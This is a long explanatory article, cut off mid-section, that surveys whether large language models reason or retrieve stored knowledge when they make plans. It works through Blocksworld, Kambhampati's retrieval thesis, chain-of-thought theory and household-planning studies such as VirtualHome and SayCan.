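# Do language models reason or retrieve when they make plans in common-sense domains?

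## Planning, stored knowledge and the problem of telling them apart

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. For decades researchers used classical planners, search programs that work from an exact description of what each action does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes recipes, repair manuals, wedding checklists and worked solutions to textbook planning exercises. When asked how to make breakfast, such a model will usually produce a sensible list of steps. The list looks the same whether the model worked out the steps from the facts in the request or reproduced what people generally write about breakfast.

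The difference between working out a plan and recalling one shows when circumstances are unusual. Suppose a request for a plan to cook eggs mentions that the only pan is dirty. A plan worked out from the facts will include washing the pan, while a recalled plan may go straight to the eggs. World knowledge, meaning what a model has stored from its training text about objects, actions and everyday tasks, is a great help most of the time, which makes it hard to tell whether a good plan came from reasoning or memory.

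### What counts as a plan

Most of the research uses classical planning problems, the simplest kind. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) represents such a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the kinds of fact that can be true or false, such as one block sitting on another, and the actions available. A state specifies whether each such fact is true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

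All of this fits in one line. Let s be the set of facts true at the moment, and let a be an action whose preconditions all belong to s. Taking a leads to the new state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) holds the facts that a makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true. Chance plays no part. A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and after which every condition in the goal is true. A plan can meet half of that definition: every step may be possible and the goal still unmet at the end. It also need not be the shortest plan available, unless the problem asks for that.

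The standard formal language for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) introduced it for a planning competition. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file, which lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

### An example with four blocks

Blocksworld is a standard toy planning problem in which a single hand moves blocks between a table and stacks, one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The usual version has four actions. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge that the problem has little direct practical significance, but call it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s.

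| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |

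Now take four blocks. C is on A, and A, B and D are on the table. The goal is to have A on B, and C and D can end up anywhere. The usual plan has four steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B.

| After this step | Hand | On the table | Stacked | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | A, B, D | C on A | B, C, D |
| Unstack C from A | holding C | A, B, D | nothing | A, B, D |
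| Put down C | empty | A, B, C, D | nothing | A, B, C, D |
| Pick up A | holding A | B, C, D | nothing | B, C, D |
| Stack A on B | empty | B, C, D | A on B | A, C, D |

The hand must put C down before it can pick up A, even though the goal doesn't require C to be on the table, because it can only pick up a block when it is empty. No shorter plan exists, since it takes one action to lift C off A, one to let go of C, and two to move A.

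In the second step, the hand could instead set C on D, and the plan would still work in four steps. The rules also allow it to set C on B. The hand could then lift A, which is now free, but couldn't complete the last step of putting A on B, because B has a block on top. The plan fails because one action removed a precondition of a later one, even though each action was allowed when it was taken.

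### Finding the actions and ordering them

Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two jobs, and that last mistake belongs to the second, which they think language models are bad at. The first job is to find out which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. This takes broad knowledge of the world, and a model trained on a large share of the web has plenty of it. The second job is to choose some of these actions and order them so that they reach the goal without any action undoing what another needs, which requires working through the details of the particular problem.

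A classical planner only orders actions that someone else has already identified and written into a domain file, which contains no hints about which to use when. Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice about which actions serve which goals. Fox and Long (2003) followed the same principle in *PDDL2.1*, which extended the language to time and quantities. So when a language model is given a domain description (the part of a prompt that sets out the actions, when each is possible and what it changes) and answers with a correct plan, the model either worked out the order of the steps or already had it, because the description doesn't include that order.

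Wedding plans and recipes usually come with no domain description. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that most published claims of planning by language models rest on such tasks, which mainly test whether a model can find the actions, because people judge the results leniently and ordering the actions often takes no work. To make an omelette, for example, the cook cracks, whisks, heats, pours and folds, and written recipes already list those steps in that order. Pouring does not undo the whisking. A reader checking the answer asks whether it sounds like an omelette, rather than checking each step to see whether the bowl was clean. In an earlier version of the study, they attributed this leniency to the lack of an agreed model of the kitchen against which to check a plan, which leads people to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt.

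The argument is good, but it comes from a critical reading of other people's papers rather than an experiment, and the wedding example is weaker than the recipe. Many wedding tasks have to happen in a particular order. The caterer needs a head count, which depends on replies to the invitations, and nobody can print the invitations before booking the hall. The task is easy for a language model because thousands of checklists already give the order.

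Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, counts past plans and standard ways of breaking a task into smaller ones as planning knowledge, alongside actions and their effects. He adds that in common-sense domains a model may be able to skip assembling a plan because it has seen a case that closely matches the problem. A plan with its steps in the correct order therefore doesn't prove that the model worked out the order.

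### Defining retrieval and reasoning

Writers on this subject use "reasoning" in several ways, and some of their disagreement is about the word. One way to define it more precisely is to ask what would change a model's output. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function from an input x to an output y under a set of assumed conditions w, called a world. For addition problems, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The default world uses base ten because most text does. A model should do about as well in base nine if its method for adding is general, and worse if its method is specific to base ten.

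In planning, x is the start and the goal, w is the domain description and y is the plan. A model *reasons* to the extent that it derives the plan from the stated rules, start and goal, so that the plan changes when one of these changes in a way that matters. It *retrieves* to the extent that the plan comes from stored plans, procedures or associations, and such a plan need not follow the stated rules.

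The four-block problem allows some easy checks of whether a model is planning or recalling a stored plan. If the goal changes to D on B, the correct plan has only two steps and leaves C where it is. A model that still began by unstacking C would be following the familiar layout rather than the goal. If the goal is again A on B but D is removed from the problem, the plan should stay the same. If the rules change so that the usual four steps no longer work, the plan must change too.

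A single plan can't show whether a model is reasoning, because the definition concerns what the model would do across many versions of a problem. A model can also fail to adjust for reasons other than relying on a stored plan. It may misread the change, or lose track of which blocks are clear while deriving a plan. Kambhampati uses a stricter standard, under which a pattern that happens to give the right answer does not count as reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that the answer is correct. Under the definition above, a model that adjusts correctly every time is reasoning even if it could never prove its plan sound.

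### Three things a model may retrieve

The most obvious candidate is a whole plan. The model need not copy it. In what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", a model rebuilds a likely text word by word and may blend several sources. There are many sources for the four-block problem. A sample prompt in *PlanBench*, a widely used set of planning tests (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), starts from the same layout with colours in place of letters: blue on orange, with red and yellow on the table beside them. The goal is orange on blue, and the printed solution matches the plan above except that the last block goes onto a different block.

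A model may instead retrieve a procedure that fits a whole type of problem. A famous one for Blocksworld is to put every block on the floor, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This procedure, given in *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), solves every instance of that paper's simplified Blocksworld, but it sometimes wastes moves by taking apart stacks that were already right. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) includes the same method, worked through in a prompt for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model of 2026, and found that it often uses this procedure too.

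Unnecessary moves can be evidence that a model is following the procedure "flatten everything, then build". In another of the PlanBench samples, red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is orange on red. Four steps are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red. GPT-4 also took red off blue and put it on the table, which made six steps. It gave the same six when the prompt asked for the plan that takes the least time. The procedure would produce this plan, but one sample proves little, and a model that searched badly could have given the same answer. In the problem with A, B, C and D, the procedure adds no unnecessary moves, because C is the only block on top of another and flattening everything means moving only C.

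Whether applying a stored procedure counts as retrieval is disputed. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) examines simple mathematics questions and concludes that applying a procedure learned from many documents is "unlike retrieval". This is partly true of the Blocksworld procedure, which produces a plan that depends on the start and the goal and solves arrangements that nobody has written down. But the procedure does not depend on the rules in the prompt. Someone worked it out for a world in which the table has room for every block and the hand can always put a block down, and a model can recall it without checking whether the prompt describes such a world. When the question is whether a plan follows from the stated rules, using the recalled procedure therefore counts as retrieval.

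The last candidate is the ordinary meaning of an action's name, which is a smaller piece of knowledge than a plan or a procedure. Anyone who knows the word "unstack" knows that one thing must be on top of another beforehand and that the two are apart afterward. That meaning covers most of the action's precondition and effect, so a model could plan from it without using the definition in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues make this point in PlanBench about the names of objects and properties as well as actions, which is why their test set includes versions with every name replaced.

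A model can combine these, much as people do when they plan. With C on A, it might recognise the layout, recall that one clears a block before moving it, rely on the everyday meaning of "put down" to conclude that the hand is now free, and then check against the stated rules that nothing is on B. Only that check is reasoning in the sense defined above, and the finished plan doesn't show which parts were reasoned and which were retrieved. It therefore often makes more sense to ask whether a model reasons or retrieves at a particular step, or across a set of related problems, than to ask this about a whole plan.

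### Why success in familiar domains settles so little

Valmeekam and colleagues write at the start of *PlanBench* that most claims about planning by language models rest on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has planned or is "merely retrieving" stored knowledge about the world. A common-sense domain here is one whose rules match what most people, and most training text, already take for granted. A model that uses the stated rules and a model that ignores them and relies on stored knowledge will therefore tend to write the same plan.

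A line of probability makes the point exact. Pretend for a moment that each plan comes wholly from one route or the other. After seeing a valid plan, the odds that the model reasoned are

(odds beforehand) × P(valid plan | reasoned) ÷ P(valid plan | retrieved).

In a familiar domain, a model is likely to succeed whether it reasons or retrieves, so a success barely changes the odds between the two explanations. A hundred more successes of the same kind add almost nothing if the stored knowledge covers all of them. Kambhampati draws a comparison with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear it may have had to think, but a good answer now is mostly evidence that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

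Even with better models, it is hard to tell reasoning from retrieval. Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models now rival classical planners, which refutes the old claim that language models cannot produce valid plans. But a high score in a familiar domain, like a low one, does not show whether a model worked out its plan or retrieved it. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) argue in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that existing tests mix up how hard a problem is with how readable its symbols are, so either could explain a failure. To tell reasoning from retrieval, an experimenter needs problems on which a plan from memory would differ from a plan worked out from the rules, or on which memory would help little.

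## What theory predicts about retrieval and reasoning

### The case for approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has made the best-known theoretical case that language models retrieve. He published an early version in Communications of the ACM in 2023. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Kambhampati calls modern models n-gram models "on steroids" and describes the one behind the first ChatGPT as roughly a 3,001-gram model. He argues that training a system to continue text gives no reason to expect principled reasoning, which often requires a hard search. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In Kambhampati's view, a language model is a giant external System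 1, a memory that is not always accurate.

In the slides of a 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati offers two explanations for why models so often seem to reason. The first is that the web contains conclusions as well as facts. If someone has already written that a buried block can't be moved until the blocks above it are, a model can repeat that conclusion without working it out. The second is that a model can use patterns to guess an answer without solving the problem. His example is random 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet every condition on a list. Nearly every random puzzle has a solution when there are few conditions per variable, and almost none does when there are many, with a sharp change in between. A learner trained on a vast number of these puzzles would probably learn to compare the number of conditions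 with the number of variables. It would then answer most puzzles correctly without looking for a solution.

The 3-SAT example is good, but the n-gram comparison is weaker. Almost no sequence of 3,000 words occurs twice, so a literal table of such sequences would be useless for a new prompt. A model must therefore generalise somehow, and the training objective alone doesn't determine how.

Kambhampati's other main argument is based on how long a language model takes to answer. The work it does for each token (a word or piece of a word) doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, conclude that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic.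 No procedure can settle every question of that kind in finite time, yet the model will answer yes or no as quickly as it answers an easy question, so its answer can only be a guess.

If models retrieve, their performance on a task should depend only on how well the training text covers it, not on the task's computational difficulty. Kambhampati draws this conclusion himself, and it makes the retrieval thesis testable.

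He applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, and says it turns planning into retrieval from memory. In his slides, he mocks a recipe for "solving" Blocksworld in which one generates a trillion problems, has a classical planner solve them, trains GPT-4 on the solutions, and then asks GPT-4 for a plan. One could just as well store the solutions in a database and look up the closest one.

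That goes too far, since a trillion solved problems might also teach a model a general method. But he has a point about the rules, because they are the same in all trillion problems. A model could learn to solve them all without using the rules in its prompt, and its plans would then depend only on the start and the goal.

### Models that propose and verifiers that check

Kambhampati still wants language models in planning systems. In the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues call LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics check correctness. For a problem written in PDDL, the hard critic can be a validator, a program that steps through the plan and checks it against the domain description. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, with either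 just the fact that the plan failed or a list of every error. This repeats until all the hard critics accept a plan.

People help write the domain description once per domain and clarify the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop itself because someone who knows the answer can unintentionally steer a model towards it.

Kambhampati argues that if a language model retrieves its verdicts on plans, there is no reason to expect it to check plans better than it makes them, unless its training text contains many corrections of similar mistakes. Self-correction sounds promising because many problems are easier to check than to solve, an intuition that Kambhampati traces to algorithms that search.

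Any plan that leaves the loop is valid if the domain description is accurate. But the loop produces nothing if the model never proposes a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues also concede that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They think their framework has the advantage on problems that no planner's input language can express.

When a validator filters out a model's bad guesses, a valid final plan is poor evidence that the model reasoned. Feedback from a validator did raise GPT-4's success in Blocksworld, but it could also help a model that only guesses well. Outside verifiers would be useful even if models do reason, just as engineers who reason about bridges still have their calculations checked by other engineers. Kambhampati's practical recommendation to use outside verifiers therefore still holds, even though the strongest models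 now rival classical planners.

### What written steps add

Theory supports Kambhampati's constant-time argument most strongly when a model must answer immediately. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare them with circuits of fixed depth, which can do many computations in parallel but few in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot decide, for inputs of every size, whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. Planning is also a search for a path, from the starting state to the goal through states linked by actions.

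It changes once the model can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it reads back as input before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal measure the gain. Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then, for a slightly idealised transformer,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(t(n)² + n²),

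where TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually equate with efficient computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a related theorem, in which T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

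The proofs use the written tokens as memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it wrote. A model could track blocks in much the same way. To determine what a block is resting on, it needs to find the last step that moved that block.

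In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues dismissed chain of thought in a footnote, arguing that it changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That objection is fair when a person has spelled out the method in the prompt, but it is weak against reasoning models, which write their own steps, and his group soon revised its view. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) calls earlier models approximate retrievers but describes OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, as trained to be "an approximate reasoner" that can adjust its computation to the query. The preview version of o1 took an average of 40 seconds on a Blocksworld problem and 84 seconds on one from Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, so its time per problem varied, although its time per token may still have been constant.

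The preview model also did worse as plans grew longer. This is weak evidence against a simple reading of the retrieval thesis, on which difficulty shouldn't matter. It is weak because long problems are also rarer in training text, which could make retrieval harder, and because a model that reasons but makes occasional mistakes would also do worse on longer plans.

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. Polynomially many tokens are also probably not enough for all planning problems. Classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete, as Valmeekam and colleagues note, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in PSPACE lie outside P.

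Kambhampati's group now disputes that the extra tokens are reasoning. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the training of reasoning models as compiling a verifier's signal into the model. The model writes intermediate text and an answer. A verifier checks the answer, but typically no one checks the intermediate text. Training then makes texts that end in correct answers more likely.

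Their best evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes together with written traces of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solving them. On mazes like those in training, the length of a model's trace could appear to track difficulty. On an open grid with no walls, where A* has almost no work to do, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote an extremely long trace and failed. In many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit. Models trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes were still highly accurate.

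These models were trained on only one kind of puzzle, so their behavior may not carry over to frontier systems. But the experiments show that intermediate text can help a model even when it isn't a sound derivation of the answer. A reasoning model has enough computation to reason through many planning problems, but only experiments can determine whether it uses the computation that way.

### People also reason better about familiar things

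Human reasoning works better on familiar material than on strange material, but part of the case for retrieval assumes that real reasoning works equally well on both. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The correct cards are D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. In another version, the cards represent drinkers and are marked beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

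In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and several language models, including GPT-3.5, on new versions of this task and two others. In the easiest task, completing comparisons such as "If puddles are bigger than seas", people and models did well whether or not the content made sense. Content mattered far more when they judged syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, people may conclude that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, few will conclude that some students are professors, though neither conclusion follows. The models showed a similar bias. On the Wason task, the models generally did better than the people, and most of them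 did clearly better with realistic rules. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, a 2025 paper, cites later work that extends the finding to the inference rules of propositional logic.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning, in both people and models, may come in degrees and depend on content. An earlier study they cite supports this for people. Mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract Wason task, even though they can clearly reason. A model that does worse on unfamiliar content may therefore still be reasoning.

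A model with these biases may also be retrieving. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire them. It might copy mistakes from text that people wrote, in which case the bias is itself retrieved. Or people and models might both have adapted to a world in which believable conclusions are usually true. Two of the models they tested, Chinchilla and the smaller version of PaLM 2, judged syllogisms largely by whether the conclusion was believable, regardless of the logic, as one would expect of a model that uses only its world knowledge.

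Kambhampati answers that people can overcome the bias when they have a reason to, and reports a preliminary study in which five people each tried a Blocksworld problem disguised with action names such as "attack" and "feast". Each received $10, plus $15 for a valid plan, and all five succeeded. Five people with one problem each is very weak evidence. Money also doesn't reliably help. Lampinen and colleagues offered some of their participants a bonus on the Wason task and saw no significant difference. Time seemed to matter more. The slowest 15% of participants, who spent over 80 seconds on the problem, did beat chance, but only with the realistic rules.

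### Blocksworld is hard and easy

Blocksworld somewhat complicates the distinction between reasoning and retrieval, because its difficulty depends on what the planner is asked to find. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) analysed a version with one action, which moves a clear block to the table or onto another clear block. Each move corresponds to two actions in the four-action version. They proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem.

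The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each upper block is in the other's way, so one has to go on the table first, and the shortest plan takes three moves instead of two. In a large problem many deadlocks can overlap, and moving a single block to the table may break several at once, so the hard part is choosing which blocks to move there.

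Finding any valid plan is easy. The flatten-and-rebuild procedure solves every solvable problem in at most 2m moves for m blocks, and the time to produce the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. But the procedure can waste many moves. For example, it uses 17 moves to take the top block off a tower of ten and leave the other nine as they were, when one move is enough.

This weakens the constant-time argument in Blocksworld, where Kambhampati's group did much of its testing. Each step of the procedure takes little computation, and the plan records the model's progress as it is written, so a model might manage the procedure even without a chain of thought. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't convincingly explain why early models failed at ordinary Blocksworld problems.

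A model that applies a remembered procedure to a new arrangement both retrieves and reasons, because it recalls the method but has to work out the order of the moves from the start and the goal. A pupil who does long division without knowing why it works does something similar. Kambhampati treats this as a matter of degree. He notes in his slides that when a prompt teaches the model a procedure, the more general the advice is, the more reasoning the model must do to apply it.

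The procedure assumes the table has room for every block, so it can fail when the rules change. Gupta and Nau also considered a table with limited room, where valid plans are still easy to find but require a different algorithm.

Asking for the shortest plan is a less reliable way to tell whether a model is using the procedure, because the shortest plan for a large problem is so hard to find that a careful reasoner might miss it too.

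### How much one success is worth

Success on a test is strong evidence that a model reasons only if a model that retrieves would be much less likely to succeed, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that a model reasons or that it retrieves, and thinks them equally likely. On a familiar task, a model that reasons might succeed 90% of the time and one that retrieves 80%. One success then raises the probability that the model reasons from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. On a task where memory is little help, a model that reasons might succeed 70% of the time and one that retrieves only 5%. One success there raises the probability from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.05), or about 93%.

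| Task | Success if reasoning | Success if retrieving | Probability of reasoning after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Memory of little help | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

The harder test is more informative even though a model that reasons would do worse on it. The observer would need 23 independent successes in a row on the familiar task to be as confident as after a single success on the harder test.

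Theory affects the probability an observer gives to reasoning before seeing any test results. Someone persuaded by Kambhampati might start at 10%. One success on the familiar task would raise that to 11%, while one on the harder test would raise it to 61%. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore update correctly on the same result and still disagree.

In practice nobody knows the percentages. If a model scores 90% on a familiar task, a defender of the retrieval thesis can say that retrieval predicted 90% too, and the result then favours neither side. A test is therefore only as informative as the grounds for believing that retrieval would fail it are strong. If the training text contains the problems and their solutions, for instance, retrieval might succeed 50% of the time instead of 5%. The same success would then raise the probability that the model is reasoning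 from 50% to 58%, rather than to 93%.

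## Plans made from world knowledge alone

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early study of household planning by language models, examined how much a model could retrieve. It tested whether models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 already had enough knowledge of daily life to turn a request like "make breakfast" into steps that a household agent could carry out, with no further training.

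### GPT-3 in a simulated home

Huang and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished homes in which a humanoid figure carries out short programs. Each step combines one of 42 basic actions, such as "walk" or "open", with the objects involved. The simulator enforces ordinary preconditions, so the figure can't take milk from a closed fridge. Crowd workers had already written programs for 292 household tasks. The researchers set 88 of these tasks aside for testing, including "Brush teeth", "Pay bills" and "Keep cats out of room", and took example plans from the rest.

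GPT-3's prompt contained one example task with its plan, followed by the name of the new task. It didn't list the allowed actions, state their preconditions or describe the home. Without rules or a starting state, GPT-3 could not deduce a plan from the prompt, so the test could not detect reasoning in the sense used here.

Huang and colleagues scored the plans for executability and correctness. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse every step and each step's preconditions held, and they averaged this over seven homes. For correctness, ten people answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. The raters saw the plans in random order, mixed with human-written ones, and didn't know where each came from.

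| Source of the plans | Judged correct | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| The same GPT-3, each step mapped to an allowed action | 66.1% | 73.1% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |

The raters accepted GPT-3's plans eight points more often than the human ones, but this is weak evidence that GPT-3 plans better than people. The human writers had to build their plans from the fixed list of actions, whereas GPT-3 could write anything. Some human plans also stopped early. One for "Change sheets and pillow cases" consists only of finding a pillow, turning to it, looking at it and picking it up. With only ten raters, the standard errors are 6.4 points for GPT-3 and 5.4 for people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

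GPT-3's 7.8% score for executability is also a poor measure of planning, because a step could fail on wording alone. The simulator has no single action for "microwave the chocolate milk", and it requires "switch on TV" where GPT-3 might write "open TV". GPT-3 had no instructions about which words to use. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, scored higher mainly because it often repeated the example plan, which was executable but accomplished a different task.

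The sample plans in Huang and colleagues' paper are more revealing than the averages. For "Read", GPT-3 sent the figure to the home office to find a novel, pick it up, sit on a chair and read. For "Decorate it", it repeated the same seven steps word for word and added "Decorate it" as an eighth. It probably took the steps from the example in its prompt. Its plans for "Vacuum" and "Pick up toys" also have the figure find a chair and sit down just before doing the job. Neither job requires sitting down, so GPT-3 seems to have been following a pattern.

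### Matching each step to an allowed action

To make the plans run, Huang and colleagues added a second, smaller language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. They computed these lists in advance for all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. GPT-3 then proposed several versions of the next step, and the program scored every pairing of a proposal â with an allowed step a:

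C(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â).

Here f turns a phrase into a list of numbers, C measures how similar two lists are, P(â) is the average log probability that GPT-3 assigned to the words of its proposal, and β sets how much that average counts. Huang and colleagues added the allowed step with the highest score to both the plan and the prompt, so GPT-3 continued from the step the figure would actually take. The plan ended when no score was high enough or when more than half of the proposals were blank. They also chose a more helpful example for each task, such as a plan for "Shave" when the task was "Apply lotion".

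Executability rose from 7.8% to 73.1%, while correctness fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. Some of GPT-3's steps combined too much for any allowed action to match, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and other plans ended too soon. Every step in one mapped plan for "Brush teeth" is on the allowed list, but the figure never brushes its teeth. It finds the toothbrush, turns to it, points at it and washes it.

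The score compares meanings and likelihoods but doesn't check preconditions, so "grab milk" would pass whether or not the fridge was open. Nearly three quarters of the plans still ran, so GPT-3 and its example must usually have put the steps in a workable order. This would be expected if text about daily life records the order of steps along with the steps. The plans were also fairly short, averaging about seven steps compared with almost ten for people's plans, and shorter plans have fewer preconditions to violate.

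### What raters fill in

Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models such as GPT-2 often left out obvious steps or just rephrased the task. One response to "Go to sleep" was the single step "Go to bed". Raters sometimes accepted plans like this, although their instructions warned that restating a task doesn't complete it. Anyone who reads "Go to bed" supplies the walk to the bedroom and the lying down without noticing. (The large GPT-3 was more thorough, and had the figure put on pajamas and slippers first.)

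A longer plan can have the same gaps and still sound plausible. For "Breakfast", GPT-3 had the figure walk to the kitchen, find cereal, pour it into a bowl, add milk, walk to the living room, sit on the couch and eat. The plan leaves out fetching the bowl, opening the fridge and carrying the cereal to the couch.

The instructions to raters encouraged this generosity. Raters judged whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario", and were told to go with their first intuition. A plan that assumes the milk is already on the counter passes this test because that is true in some kitchens, whereas the simulator tested plans in seven particular homes.

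The rating gap between GPT-3 and people also appears without VirtualHome's restricted vocabulary. In *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate plans for 250 everyday goals on a five-point scale. GPT-3's plans averaged 4.84 with no examples in the prompt and 4.90 with five, against 4.57 for human-written plans. GPT-3 also scored higher on the order of the steps. Brahman and colleagues then trained smaller models to write plans under an added condition, such as seeing a movie "at home", and to revise existing plans to fit one. Raters judged 93% of the new plans and 86% of the revisions valid. Changing a plan to suit a condition is closer to reasoning than writing one from a task name, but the models may still have been retrieving familiar responses, since GPT-3 had generated the training conditions and what to do when a store is closed, for example, is common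 knowledge.

Scoring plans with a program instead of raters helps, but it can also give odd results. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, ran plans in VirtualHome and compared the changes each made to the home with those made by a human-written plan. They also extended the method of Huang and colleagues by adding information about which objects the home contained. With a version of GPT-2 as the planner, this raised the share of steps that ran from 16.4% to 50.8%, and the correctness score from 33.3% to 49.0%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from not knowing what was in the particular home. But the smallest GPT-2 also scored 33.4% for correctness with plans that averaged about one step, so a plan that does almost nothing can apparently get a third of the full score.

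### The benefit of the doubt

Valmeekam and colleagues count the study by Huang and colleagues among those that give plausible plans the benefit of the doubt, and the study's results support that view. Mapping GPT-3's steps to actions the environment allowed made its plans far more likely to run, but raters rated them lower. Kambhampati gives an example from outside research, a 2023 news story about travel guidebooks written largely by language models, which disappointed buyers who had mistaken them for usable plans.

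Huang and colleagues can fairly reply that they were trying to extract knowledge. They asked whether models *already contain* the information needed for household tasks, reported executability alongside correctness, and described the raters' mistakes themselves. The two sides mostly agree on that question, since Kambhampati calls language models a rich source of approximate knowledge about how the world works, provided that people check it. The objection is much stronger against anyone who cites the 77.9% as evidence that GPT-3 could plan.

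### Letting the robot veto a step

Valmeekam and colleagues raise their objection against SayCan as well, a Google system for controlling a kitchen robot, though they acknowledge that it filters the model's suggestions by what the robot can do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the robot a set of skills, each a short routine with a label such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

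p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill will succeed, given the current state).

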